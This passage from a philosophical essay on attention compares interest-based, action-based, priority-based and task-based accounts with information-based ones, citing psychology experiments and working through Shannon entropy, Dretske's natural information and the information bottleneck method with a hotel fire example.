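The first mark keeps the account informative. If every passing aim created a need, the account would mean only that attention does whatever the person's current action requires. *Attending Well in the Attention Economy* treats basic needs as more central, but it also counts instrumental needs, such as the cook's need for leeks, in order to follow attention from moment to moment. Including instrumental needs makes the account somewhat less informative.

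The account might also be trivial because any evolved capacity has to serve needs somehow, or it wouldn't have lasted. Johnson replies that attention has the special job of regulating the other capacities so that they do serve needs. If someone keeps staring at a dull rock while a predator approaches in plain view, she may see the rock perfectly well, and the fault is in her attention. But fear and hunger also redirect perception and thought towards what a creature needs, so Johnson would have to say more to distinguish attention from them.

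The person staring at the rock is still attending, but badly, so needs determine how well someone attends but not whether they are attending. Johnson's account is therefore weaker than Jennings's, and a defender of the information account could accept nearly all of it, because they separate what attention is from what it is for.

### Rewarded colours

If people rank things by their interests, making something valuable should change its rank. Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis tested this in 2011. People first searched for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and reported whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. One colour usually earned them five cents and the other usually earned one. Then the payments stopped and the task changed to finding the odd shape out, such as a diamond among circles. Colour was now irrelevant, but on half the trials one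 of the other shapes was red or green. The colour that had usually earned five cents slowed people's responses, which took about two thirds of a second, by roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The effect is small but lasting. Anderson and Yantis retested people more than six months later, without further payment, and the old colours still slowed them.

It is less certain that the money caused the slowing. Anderson and his colleagues found none in people who had trained without pay. But in 2016 Sha and Jiang did find slowing after unpaid training, and paying people didn't make it significantly larger. Having searched for red hundreds of times may be enough to cause it.

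Even if the money did cause the effect, the result is awkward for an interests account. Participants have no evident interest in looking at red, since it no longer pays and looking at it slows them down. Training seems to have given the colour a weight that outlasts their interest in earning money from it. An information account can treat this weight as one more bias in the competition between signals. On Johnson's account, a mechanism that usually serves people's needs is misfiring. Johnson cites Anderson's 2016 argument that the attentional biases of addicts also appear in these laboratory experiments with arbitrary rewards. If so, the mechanism is ordinary, and addiction is a disorder because of its effect on the person's ability to meet her needs.

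A better test is to change what people want without retraining them. In 2014, Eva Pool and colleagues paired a neutral image with the smell of chocolate, and afterwards the image drew people's attention. In a second experiment, half the participants ate their fill of chocolate after the pairing, and the image no longer drew their attention. A fixed weight can't explain this, because only their appetite had changed. But in a 2017 experiment by De Tommaso and colleagues, a cue that thirsty people had learned to associate with a drink still drew their attention after they had drunk enough. So interests seem to influence some cases of capture, while others seem to depend only on learned weights.

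### One's own name

In a dichotic listening experiment in 1959, Neville Moray had people repeat aloud the message in one ear, and four out of twelve noticed their own name in the other. Noelle Wood and Nelson Cowan found nearly the same proportion in 1995, with nine out of 26. About two thirds of the participants in each study missed their names, although the finding is popularly described as people reliably catching their names across a crowded room.

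Names still seem to have some advantage. In a preregistered replication in 2021, Röer and Cowan found that people's own names captured attention and that other unexpected words did not. But people have heard their names many thousands of times, usually with some reason to respond, so these experiments can't separate the effect of interest from the effect of practice.

A 2001 experiment by Andrew Conway, Cowan and Michael Bunting bears more directly on Jennings's theory. It found that 65% of people with low working-memory capacity noticed their names, compared with 20% of those with high capacity. People with high capacity presumably care just as much about their names, so they were probably concentrating harder on the task, which made them less likely to notice. This gives some support to Jennings's claim that the system weighs a striking stimulus against what the person is trying to do.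 But someone who rejects her theory could say that people with high capacity simply have better filters.

### The self that ranks

Jennings's most controversial claim is that a self ranks a person's interests. If a person attends because something inside her surveys and ranks her interests, that thing already seems to be attending. Explaining how it attends would require another self inside it, and so on. Psychologists call this inner person a *homunculus*. Jennings quotes Raja Parasuraman's 1998 suggestion that some researchers resist the idea of a special control area for attention because it seems to put a homunculus in the brain. Long before neuroscience, philosophers in India had a similar dispute. The Nyāya school held that a self directs attention as an instrument, while Buddhist philosophers denied that there was any central self to direct it.

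Jennings can answer that she defines the self as the interests taken together, not as a spectator of them. The members of a club can vote on who stays without hiring somebody else to do the voting. The comparison also helps with the worry that the account is circular because the self ranks the interests while the ranking decides which interests make up the self. A club's members both make up the club and decide its membership. In *Attention and Mental Control*, Jennings (2022) returns to the charge of an unscientific homunculus and maintains that a scientifically grounded account of mental control is possible.

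But a club has rules for voting, and Jennings needs something in the brain that works like those rules. She suggests slow oscillations, the rhythmic rise and fall in the firing of many neurons over a wide area, which some neuroscientists think can influence how smaller groups of neurons fire. She compares this to videos in which metronomes that start out of time gradually synchronize, only because the table they share carries vibrations between them. In the interview she admits that she isn't sure what the table would be in the brain. Monica Rosenberg and colleagues have found that they can predict how well people attend from the strength of networks across the whole brain. That fits Jennings's view of attention as a large-scale process, but it doesn't show that a self controls it.

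A sceptic may therefore say that the interests compete and that "ranking" is just a name for the result. This would seriously damage Jennings's theory, which distinguishes attention from filtering by feedback from the set of interests. It would do less damage to Bradley's and Johnson's theories. Bradley's requires an interest to prompt the activity, Johnson's requires attention to have served people's needs, and neither requires a self with powers of its own.

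### Focus without attention

Dayer and Jennings (2021), in *Attention in Skilled Behavior*, agree with the philosopher John Sutton that the concentration of good cricketers isn't conscious, deliberate attention. They argue that automatic processing can also produce focus, so a batter facing a fast bowler may be less attentive than they seem. The cricketer Kumar Sangakkara has described batting as something to do mindlessly. Research on choking under pressure points in a similar direction. One explanation is that pressure leads experts to monitor their own movements, which spoils their performance.

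This conclusion is less strange for someone who holds, as Jennings does in *The Attending Mind* (2020), that people can act on and experience the world without attention. It is still uncomfortable, because the batter is highly selective and badly wants to stay in, yet may not be attending. Wu takes the opposite view of such cases in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*. He thinks automatic attention is a crucial part of skill in sport, the arts and medicine, and that his critics miss it because people are often unaware of it.

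Asking what the batter is attending to resolves part of the disagreement. Dayer and Jennings borrow a distinction from David Papineau between the action a person means to perform and its components. Someone learning to knit has to think about sliding the right needle through the first loop on the left one, from front to back. With practice, she attends to a larger unit of the work, inserting the needle, and thinking about the details again would probably make the stitch worse. The batter can likewise attend to playing the shot without attending to her elbows.

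Her focus on the ball may be largely automatic, but Jennings's test seems to count it as attention. She would focus differently if a child ran onto the pitch, or if the batter had decided to let this ball go by, so her other interests do affect her focus. Someone who denies that she is attending would have to show that nothing else she cares about can influence the process while it is running. Jennings (2020) observes in *Attention, Action, and Responsibility* that the habits behind a skill make control more reliable but less flexible. If attention depends on feedback from a person's interests, her attention to the parts of a skill should fade gradually as the skill becomes habitual.

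Bradley's definition handles these cases more simply. The batter is engrossed in the ball and attends to it. A practised knitter following a television show isn't engrossed in her stitches, so she doesn't attend to them, however well she knits.

Her mind may also wander. Dayer and Jennings imagine her suddenly remembering that her friend likes stripes and changing the stitch for the next row. Her interest in pleasing her friend has steered her thoughts without deliberate control. Dayer and Jennings treat mind-wandering as spontaneous thought under little constraint from attention. On Jennings's view, then, a single interest can direct someone's thoughts without any ranking by their whole set of interests. Johnson, however, is willing to call some mind-wandering attention to whatever the mind has wandered to.

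### Things that matter to no one

People also attend to cracks in the ceiling, the number plates of parked cars and strangers' coughing, and it is hard to believe that they have an interest in all of these.

Sometimes there is an interest in the background. A bored person wants relief from boredom, and a volunteer tracking a red dot on a laboratory screen wants to do what she agreed to do. But if an interest is a tendency to seek something out and respond to it, someone could treat every glance at a crack as proof of an interest in cracks, and no case could count against the theory. So there has to be other evidence of the interest. For example, the person looking at the crack might look for cracks in other rooms, or might stop looking when her wants change, as the people who had eaten enough chocolate did.

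Johnson has a better reply. A writer trying to finish a paragraph may be unable to ignore a smell of smoke from the next room. It could be a fire or burnt toast, and she can't tell which until she has noticed it. A creature that noticed only what it already knew to be important would often notice too late. Attending to many things that turn out not to matter can therefore be part of a capacity that serves the creature's needs.

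Jennings can't use this reply so freely, because her test applies to each act of selection. She can point out that a surgeon may ignore a bang during an operation that makes everyone in the waiting room look up. But a loud enough explosion would presumably distract the surgeon too, whatever she cares about. Jennings would have to say that the explosion didn't at first get the surgeon's attention, though most people would call it a perfect example of something that did. The alternative is to follow Bradley, who defined only active attention, and leave the involuntary kind to an information account.

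## Accounts that start from action, priority or the task

An explosion loud enough to distract a surgeon also makes her look up, and Wayne Wu thinks a theory of attention should begin with that response. For him, attending to something is selecting it as the thing to deal with. Sebastian Watzl begins with how a mind orders its own states by priority, and Christopher Mole with what it takes to do a task attentively. None of these accounts depends on the brain having limited capacity, as Broadbent's did, and none defines attention by what matters to the person attending. Interests still come into all three, though at different points.

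### Two balls and two legs

Wu built on an idea that Odmar Neumann and Alan Allport put forward in separate papers in 1987. Neisser had traced much of selection to the limits of the body, but Neumann and Allport traced it to the need to keep to one course of action. That need applies just as much to someone solving a crossword clue in her head, even though the limits of her hands and eyes don't affect the task.

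Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011), explains the point with a football and a basketball. A player can see both balls and can kick either one with either leg, so she has four possible actions:

| What she sees | Kick with the left leg | Kick with the right leg |
|---|---|---|
| The football | possible | taken |
| The basketball | possible | possible |

She can do only one of these at a time. If nothing links the sight of one ball to the movement of one leg, she won't kick at all. Wu calls this the *many-many problem*, because there are many things to respond to and many possible responses. In the table, the player solves it by letting the sight of the football guide her right leg. On his account, selecting the football to guide her kick is attending to it.

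A faster brain wouldn't solve the problem. Even if she could work out all four kicks at once, she couldn't kick both balls with both legs. Real situations also offer far more than four possibilities. The football has a colour, a texture and a position, but only the position matters for the kick. Thinking raises the same problem. To recall the capital of Germany, she has to use what she remembers about Germany and ignore what she remembers about France.

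In Wu's later one-line definition, a subject attends to a target when she mentally selects it to guide her action. Mental actions count, such as committing a number to memory. The words "subject" and "mentally" exclude gumball machines and single neurons, but they raise a difficulty when someone reaches for a glass. She intends only to pick it up, but guiding her hand also requires the exact width of the glass where her fingers will close, which she doesn't have in mind. Perhaps part of her visual system selects that width without her. Wu replies that the reaching would then be hers but the perceiving that guides it would not, which he considers absurd.

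The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, whom Wu cites, think that one stream of visual processing mainly programs movements while another mainly serves thought. Someone who accepts that division could object that the woman reaches but her visual system handles the measurements, much as she walks uphill but her body adjusts her blood pressure.

Interests enter Wu's account through intention. If a woman means to drive in a nail and her hand closes on the teapot, her behaviour makes no sense. So in an intentional action, the intention has to influence what she selects. In *Experts and Deviants* (2016), Wu compares this influence to setting the switches on a railway, which determine the train's track without pushing it. He illustrates this with an experiment that Alfred Yarbus published in 1967, in which people looked at a single painting under different instructions. Their eyes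 lingered on the figures when Yarbus told them to remember the clothes, and on the faces when he asked them to estimate how long the man in the picture had been away. They presumably intended to follow the instruction, but they didn't plan the individual eye movements.

An intention is only one way of solving the problem. In *Prècis of Movements of the Mind*, Wu uses *bias* for any internal factor that puts one possible action ahead of the others and explains why it happened. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with Buridan's donkey, which would starve halfway between two identical bales of hay if nothing favoured either. The donkey might arbitrarily decide on the left-hand bale, or sunlight on one of the bales might draw the donkey towards it. On Wu's account, the donkey attends to the bale it goes for in both cases, even though in the second case the bale's brightness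 drew it there and it had no preference between the two.

### Jumping, squirming and switching on the light

Jennings and Bence Nanay argued in 2016 that some actions involve no many-many problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their objection, when a person jumps at something surprising or squirms at something disgusting, the stimulus produces the response directly, and she doesn't select it from several. If jumping in this way is still an action, then there can be action without selection, and so perhaps without attention.

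Wu has several answers. In *Experts and Deviants* he allows that an agent may have only one thing to act on and one thing to do, provided the agent can also do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, in his view, the selection can happen in advance, so that the link between stimulus and response is already in place. A sprinter waiting for the gun would be an example. In his direct reply, *Action always involves attention* (2019), he argues that Jennings and Nanay misunderstand what he means by a pure reflex, which is a case where the stimulus leaves only one possible response. Since an action isn't a pure reflex, Wu concludes that more than one response must be possible.

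This makes counterexamples hard to find. If the woman couldn't help jumping, Wu can call the jump a reflex, and if she could have stayed still, he can count staying still as the other option. But the fact that she could have stayed still doesn't show that she selected anything, just as the fact that a thermostat could have left the heating off doesn't show that it selected anything. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), a commentary on Wu's book, also objects that prior causes make some intentional actions inevitable, so the people who perform them aren't choosing among causally possible alternatives. Wu would lose little by giving up the claim that every action involves attention, since selecting something for action could still be a way of attending to it.

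People also seem to attend to some things without acting on them. A woman writing an email hears a motorbike go past, notices it and carries on typing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wu thinks that even when something captures attention in this way, the person is in some way ready to act on it. He also counts storing something in memory as a response. If both count, the woman has probably responded to the motorbike. But the more things count as responses, the harder it is to distinguish Wu's account from the textbook definition of attention as selection for further processing, which is an information account.

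Watzl objects with the example of someone who comes home and switches on the light out of habit. She has selected the switch as the target of her movement, but perhaps so automatically that her attention isn't on it. Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, asks what guides her hand, since she doesn't reach at random. If she neither sees the switch nor remembers where it is, she hasn't selected it, and the case isn't a counterexample. If she does see or remember it, Wu sees no reason to deny that she attends to it automatically. She might well not notice doing so. People move their eyes one to three times a second, or 61,000 to 184,000 times in a 17-hour day, and are unaware of most of these movements.

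That is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of when they are attending, but it isn't evidence that they are attending in any particular case. Wu thinks the burden of proof is on his critics, because experimenters already treat selection for a task as attention. They get people to attend to something by setting a task that people can do only by selecting it. But nobody sets a task for the woman coming home, and whether habits resemble what people do in those experiments is part of the dispute.

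Laura Bickel supplies some of the missing evidence in *Why the performance of habit requires attention* (2024). Psychologists have traditionally recognised two influences on attention, a person's conscious intentions and the striking features of what is in front of her. Habitual actions seem to depend on neither, which makes them look inattentive. Bickel draws on research showing that a person's past dealings with similar things also influence what she selects, by biasing the competition between stimuli without her noticing. On this view, the light switch has an advantage over the coat hook beside it because she has used the switch on hundreds of earlier evenings. If so, experience directs attention in habitual action, and Watzl's example is much less convincing.

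Bickel's reply doesn't help an interests account, because the influence of the past can outlast a person's interests, as Anderson's work on rewarded colours suggests. Jennings has claimed that all scientists who study habits deny that habitual actions involve attention. Wu answers that the scientists' data clearly show only the absence of focused or deliberate attention.

Another critic, Denis Buehler, has looked for a counterexample in experiments on the *attentional blink*. In these experiments, people watch a rapid series of items and try to report two targets, and they often miss the second if it follows soon after the first. Joo and colleagues found in 2009 that people don't miss the second target when it is two groups of circles and they have to report which group has the larger average size. Buehler infers that people can select something and report it without attending to it. Wu has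 the better reading of this experiment, because Joo and colleagues wrote only that *focused* attention was absent, and Wu quotes their remark that people judge average size best when they spread their attention out.

### An ordering of mental states

For Watzl, guiding action is only one of the things attention can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 2017 theory as treating attention as a general process of putting some things before others, whether because of a bottleneck, a plan or something else. In his view, attention is the activity of giving one's mind a *priority structure* by ordering the parts of one's own mental life, such as seeing a page or hearing a voice.

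This ordering works like "greater than" does for numbers. If x > y means that state x has priority over state y, then:

- no state has priority over itself;
- if x > y, then it is false that y > x;
- if x > y and y > z, then x > z.

The ordering can be partial, meaning that some pairs of states may have no ranking at all.

Suppose a passenger on a train is reading a novel. She sees the page (P), hears a couple talking across the aisle (T), and feels a slight ache in her knee (K). While the novel absorbs her, the ordering is:

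P > T and P > K

Neither the talk nor the ache has priority over the other. Then the couple start to quarrel about money and she listens in:

T > P and P > K, and therefore T > K

She still sees the page and her knee still aches. One pair has swapped places in the ranking, and a previously unranked pair is now ranked because of the third rule. Her shift of attention consists in these changes.

A list of her mental states would leave out this shift, because its three entries would be the same before and after. Watzl (2018), in *Is Attention a Non-Propositional Attitude?*, contrasts two pictures of the mind that differ on this point. On the first, a mind is a bundle of attitudes, such as judging that grass is green or wanting a cup of coffee, and attention might be one more attitude, taken towards a sound or a grey square. Watzl thinks this fits the way people talk but is wrong. He defends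 the second picture, on which attention is the structure that organises the attitudes. When something captures a person's attention, her mind passively acquires such a structure, and when she pays attention, she maintains one.

The ordering shows which state comes first, but not by how much. A passenger who can no longer follow her novel and one who merely prefers the quarrel could have the same three rankings. Since attention comes in degrees, a full description needs more than the ordering.

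Watzl's main argument connects attention with having a point of view. He quotes the philosopher Tim Crane's remark that a creature with a mind, unlike a daffodil, has a perspective on things. Watzl thinks that describing how someone attends is describing her perspective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also claims that a mind without a priority structure would have no perspective and so could not belong to a conscious creature, which would mean that every conscious creature attends. Jennings has suggested experts absorbed in a performance as a counterexample.

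Babies may be a harder case. Watzl borrows the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of adult attention to a spotlight and a baby's to a lantern that lights up everything at once. If a baby's attention really did light up everything equally, no state would have priority over any other, and on Watzl's argument the baby would have no perspective. He would have to say that the lantern is a little brighter in some directions. (His claim runs only from consciousness to attention. He accepts recent evidence that people can also attend unconsciously.)

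The passenger's mental states carry information about the page, the quarrel and her knee, but their priority structure isn't a further piece of information. Watzl's ordering can come from any source, whereas Jennings's ranking has to come from the person's interests. The passenger's interest in other people's quarrels may explain why the talk took priority, but a flickering light in the carriage could have taken priority without interesting her.

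### Adding up a bill

Watzl's passenger has a priority structure whether or not she is trying to do anything, but Mole's account requires her to be trying to do something. In *Attention Is Cognitive Unison* (2010), he compares attention to unison in an orchestra. No single player is the unison, and the players involved change from piece to piece, but all those who are playing must play the same thing. Similarly, a person does a task attentively when the mental resources she could knowingly use for it aren't busy with anything else.

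A man adding up a restaurant bill can use his eyesight, his memory for sums and the inner voice he uses to carry the tens. If a song running through his head occupies that inner voice, he is giving the bill only part of his attention. The smell of coffee doesn't reduce his attention to the bill, because he couldn't use his sense of smell to add. If he were choosing coffee beans instead, he would need his sense of smell but not his memory for sums. Mole concludes that it is a mistake to look for one process that is attention, because different tasks require different processes.

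This fits the history of the search for the bottleneck, in which the point of selection seemed to change with the task. It also fits one interpretation of biased competition, in which selection results from the whole competition rather than from any single signal. But it doesn't rule out a common description at a higher level. Wu would say that the man selects the figures in order to add them and the smell in order to choose the beans, and that both are selection for action.

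According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yair Levy objected in 2019 that treating most attention as partial gives a poor account of activities such as listening and observing. Listening always takes some attention, though a person can listen more or less attentively. If a student follows a lecture while planning dinner, Mole can describe her as listening with partial attention, but it is harder to explain why she has to be attending at all. Limping is a manner of walking, and people can walk without it. If attention is likewise only a manner of doing things, it seems that people should be able to listen without it.

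Mole replied in *Attention and Attentiveness* (2024), which defends his argument for this kind of view, known as adverbialism. An adverbialist can point out that the meaning of some verbs already includes a manner. Nobody can whisper without speaking softly, yet people whisper more or less softly. In the same way, listening could be hearing with at least some of the relevant resources working to follow the sound. That answers the objection in outline, but it requires a minimum amount of cooperation among those resources, and the comparison with unison doesn't set that minimum. Philipp Koralus keeps the idea that attention is a manner but models an attentive task on answering a question, which may handle divided attention better because a student can work on two questions at once.

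Mind-wandering creates a deeper problem because it seems to involve no task. Zachary Irving argued in 2016 that it is unguided attention. Roughly, a person's attention is guided if she would feel pulled back to her topic when distracted from it. When her mind wanders, she drifts from one topic to the next without feeling pulled back to any of them. Her thoughts still often drift towards her goals, such as a job she wants or a present she has to buy. So on Irving's view, goals can cause episodes of attention that no task regulates.

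If Irving is right, attention doesn't require a task. Mole could count each passing thought as a small task. But then humming the song would be a task too, and the man with the bill would be switching attentively between two tasks, when he is supposed to be an example of distraction. Or Mole could deny that mind-wandering is attention, which seems wrong for a daydreamer who doesn't hear the doorbell. Watzl has less trouble here, since the daydream clearly has priority over the bell. Wu's approach also has less trouble. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats a wandering mind as one that automatically selects a thought to follow.

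### An agent, a point of view and a task

Each of these accounts requires something besides information. Wu's requires an agent, Watzl's a subject with a point of view, and Mole's a task that someone understands. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) gives a reason to expect this. It argues that the digital world contains no more information for someone who can't use a computer than a jungle does for someone who can't find her way through one. People who complain of too much information must therefore mean too much *relevant* information, and what is relevant depends on how the agent is organised. The paper criticises the tradition of Broadbent and Simon, but the targets that Wu's agent selects and the resources that Mole's task calls for depend on the agent's organisation in the same way.

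It is less clear that any of the three accounts requires interests. Sunlight can settle which bale Buridan's donkey goes for, but the donkey is also hungry. If it weren't hungry, it would lose nothing by standing between the bales. It would still face a many-many problem in the sense that it could move in more than one way, and Wu's definition requires no more than that. Deliberate attention does require an intention, and an agent that intends to find something is disposed to look for it and respond when it turns up. That may be enough for taking an interest, in a thin sense, but not for having a stake, because people can intend to find things that make no difference to them.

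On Watzl's account, the answer depends on what a point of view is, and his formal ordering fits two readings. On the first, a point of view is only an ordering of mental states, so a rule that always put the brightest thing first could produce one. The states would still have to be mental, since a printer also orders its jobs but has no point of view. The second follows Crane's idea that a creature with a point of view has a world of its own. It is hard to see what would make that world the creature's own if nothing in it mattered to the creature.

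Mole's account comes closest to explaining attention without interests. A task determines which resources are relevant, whether or not anyone cares about the result. A clerk can spend the day attentively adding up strangers' bills without minding whether the totals are high or low, or even right. He presumably cares about his wages, but that explains why he took the job, not what makes his adding attentive. He does have to understand what adding up a bill involves, and on Mole's account we would look for that same understanding in a machine given the job.

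## What "information" means in an account of attention

A clerk adding up bills and his calculator both handle information, but whether both select it in the sense that matters for attention depends on what "information" means. Engineers use the word for a quantity measured in bits. Philosophers more often use it for what a signal indicates or represents, and in ordinary talk it usually means something worth knowing. An information account of attention is a different theory on each of these readings, and only some of these theories make no reference to interests.

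### Counting bits

Broadbent took his idea of limited capacity from communication theory, which leaves out meaning. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats communication as the problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. Messages often mean something, but Shannon considers this irrelevant to the engineering, because the system has to work for any message the sender might pick. The engineer needs to know only the possible messages and how likely each one is.

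If a source X produces each message x with probability p(x), its *entropy* is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible messages, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely messages have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one the sender picked. Entropy is zero when the receiver already knows which message is coming, and for a given number of messages it is highest when all are equally likely.

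Real channels are noisy, so engineers also measure how much a received signal Y reduces uncertainty about what the sender sent. This is now called *mutual information*:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 zeros and ones a second, in equal proportions, and noise flips one in a hundred. The channel transmits 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the received signal doesn't show which digits are wrong. If noise made every received digit independent of the one sent, about 500 a second would still be right by chance, the same as from tossing a coin, but the mutual information would be zero.

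The amount of information in this sense does not depend on what the digits stand for. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* points out that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain the same amount.

### The wallpaper and the fire

Suppose a hotel guest can attend to only one of two channels. One reports which of eight equally likely wallpaper patterns is on the wall of the room next door. The other reports whether the hotel is on fire, which has a probability of 1/16. Neither channel ever makes a mistake, and the wallpaper has nothing to do with the fire. The entropies are:

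- wallpaper: log₂ 8 = 3 bits
- fire: −(1/16) log₂ (1/16) − (15/16) log₂ (15/16) ≈ 0.34 bits

A selector that maximises bits will pick the wallpaper, which provides about nine times as much Shannon information.

The guest should obviously pick the fire channel, and a second calculation shows why. The *value of information* is the amount by which a signal lowers the expected loss from the best available plan. Suppose that she loses 100 if she stays during a fire, and 10 if she leaves, whether or not there is a fire.

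| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always stay | 1/16 × 100 = 6.25 |
| Always leave | 10 |
| Leave only when the channel reports a fire | 1/16 × 10 = 0.625 |

Without a signal, her best plan is to stay, with an expected loss of 6.25. The fire channel lets her reduce this to 0.625, so it is worth 5.625 to her. The wallpaper channel is worth nothing, because no pattern would change what she should do.

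A defender of bit-counting might object that entropy is an average, and that most of the fire channel's reports are unsurprising reports of no fire. The report of a fire, taken alone, carries log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and each wallpaper report carries only 3. A selector that went by the surprise of individual reports would therefore turn to the fire when one broke out. But this depends on fires being rare. If their probability rose to 1/4, a report of fire would carry only 2 bits and the selector would go back to the wallpaper. Meanwhile the fire channel would have become more valuable, at 7.5. (The guest's best plan without it would now be to leave, at a cost of 10, and with it her expected cost would be 2.5.)

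Weighting signals by precision doesn't help either, since both channels are perfectly reliable.

The value of the fire channel can also change while the bits stay the same. If staying during a fire meant a loss of only 5 for the guest, leaving would never be worth the trouble, and the channel would be worth nothing to her. It would also be worth nothing if she were locked in her room. The channel would still provide 0.34 bits in both cases. Value depends on what she can do and how bad each outcome is for her, and Shannon's formulas include neither.

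An information account of attention can use bits to measure how much information gets through, but it needs something else to explain which information does. This isn't a criticism of Shannon, who was measuring channels, or of Broadbent, who never held that people attend to whatever has the most bits.

### Signals that are about something

The obvious difference between the two reports is that one is about a fire and the other is about wallpaper. Dretske (1983) observes in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that averages of bits can't capture such a difference. We can average the amount of information in two messages, but we can't average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married.

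Dretske uses conditional probabilities, as Shannon did, but to define what a single signal indicates. A signal carries the information that something is true if and only if, given what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is true is 1 with the signal and less than 1 without it. A working fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have been in the woods. A coincidence carries no information, because one thing has to depend on the other in a lawful way. Philosophers often call information in this sense *natural information*.

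Dretske requires a probability of 1 for several reasons. One is that information should survive perfect copying. If a photocopy carries the information in a letter, and the letter carries information about a wedding, then the photocopy should carry the information about the wedding too. With a threshold of 0.9, two links with a probability of 0.91 each could make a chain that falls below it, so information could be lost even though each link met the threshold. Another reason is the connection between information and knowledge. Nobody can know that a ball is red just because it came from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones.

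The requirement is demanding. If burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm under normal conditions, the alarm doesn't carry the information that there is a fire, even when there is one. Dilworth (2004) notes that Ruth Millikan uses a weaker, statistical idea, the "local natural sign", which allows probabilities below 1. An alarm that occasionally responds to toast could still be a sign of fire in this sense.

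Natural information has an important advantage for an information account. Dretske thinks it existed before minds did and that minds developed out of it. He objects to the view that information exists only for those who interpret it, because he wants to explain why people can interpret signals and television sets can't. An explanation that began with interpreters would assume what it was meant to explain. If he is right, a creature could select information without having any interests.

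The objectivity of information on Dretske's account has a weak point. A spring in the fuel gauge might break, or a prankster might move the needle, and if we counted every such possibility, no signal would carry information. Dretske therefore treats some conditions as fixed, much as we call a pocket empty although there is dust in it. He admits that what we treat as fixed is partly a practical matter. A critic could say that this makes information depend on interests, since a pilot has reason to take possible faults in a fuel gauge more seriously than a motorist does. But these are the interests of whoever is judging the gauge, and they don't show that a system using the gauge must have interests of its own.

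A more serious problem is that a single signal carries so much natural information. A signal that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it isn't a circle. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone has pressed the button. A report of a fire in a hotel carries the information that there is oxygen in the building.

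Dretske's account of recognition is about how a mind gets from this abundance to a single belief. A woman who glances into a well-lit room and sees 28 people can only guess at the number, even though her experience contains the information that there are 28. To recognise something as an apple, a person has to pick out the information that it is an apple and drop the information about its size, its colour and the orange next to it. On this account, a computer that only passed on everything it received would not recognise anything.

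This makes recognition a kind of selection, which fits an account of attention in terms of information. But selecting natural information can't be sufficient for attention, because thermostats do it. A thermostat responds to the temperature of a room and not to the colour of its walls, although light from the walls also reaches it.

### What a signal is supposed to indicate

People also attend to false alarms, but natural information is never false. (Dretske thinks false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.) So when toast sets off the alarm and the hotel guest thinks there is a fire, the content of her thought must come from something other than natural information. Several philosophers have proposed that it comes from the *function*, or job, of a state or signal.

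Dretske illustrates this with maps. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water. It still means water where a careless mapmaker has drawn a lake that doesn't exist. In a child's brain, learning takes the mapmaker's place. Adults show her birds and things that aren't birds, and correct her, until some state of her brain responds consistently to birds. If an aeroplane later sets off that state and she calls out "bird", she is mistaken, because learning gave that state the function of responding to birds.

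Dretske argues that training can give a state so definite a content. All the water a child learns from contains oxygen, yet she learns the concept of water and not that of oxygen. To show this, Dretske proposes testing her on rust or air, which also contain oxygen. She doesn't respond to them as water, which shows that the properties she responds to are those that indicate water.

In Millikan's theory, functions can come from evolution as well as learning, and the content of a signal depends on the creatures that use it. When a honeybee dances, other bees fly in the direction the dance indicates. This behavior has lasted because they have often found nectar there, so the dance means that there is nectar in that place, even if someone has cut the flowers.

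Nicholas Shea accommodates both sources with what he calls *task functions*. Roughly, a task function is an outcome that a system brings about reliably, from different inputs and in varying conditions, and that has the right sort of origin. That origin can be natural selection, learning, a designer's intention, or a contribution to an organism's own survival. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of his book, gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for earthworms. Shea thinks task functions determine which outcomes count as successes. Correct representation then helps to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails.

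On this reading, attention is the selection of states that have content because of their functions. This account covers false alarms without reference to what anyone cares about. But it doesn't explain why the guest should attend to the fire rather than the wallpaper, because the report about the wallpaper has content too.

### Compressing a signal

One mathematical method does deal with relevance. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, object to the widespread belief that information theory has nothing to offer on the subject. They propose that the relevant part of a signal X is whatever it indicates about some other variable Y. The method looks for a compressed version of the signal, T, that keeps as much information about Y as possible while discarding as much of X as possible. Formally, it minimises:

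I(T;X) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much of the original signal the compressed version retains, and the second measures how much it reveals about Y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β = 0, the method penalizes detail without rewarding it, so it puts every signal into a single category. As β rises, the method makes finer distinctions. It groups signals that support nearly the same predictions about Y.

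The hotel has 16 possible states, since each of the eight patterns can occur with or without a fire. Its entropy is about 3.34 bits. If Y is whether there is a fire, the eight states without a fire all support one prediction and the eight with a fire all support another, so a compressed signal needs only two categories. These keep the 0.34 bits about the fire and drop the 3 bits about the wallpaper. If Y is the wallpaper pattern, the compressed signal keeps the eight patterns and drops the fire. The method is equally valid for both choices. If Y is the complete state of the hotel, a bit about wallpaper counts as much as a bit about fire.

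The method defines relevance precisely, but only relative to a choice of Y, as Tishby and colleagues acknowledge. For a recording of speech, Y could be the words if the aim is to transcribe them, or the speaker's identity if the aim is to find out who is talking. An older method, rate-distortion theory, required engineers to decide in advance how bad each kind of error would be, and that decision determined which features mattered. The newer method uses the statistics to work out how bad each kind of error is, but someone must first supply Y.

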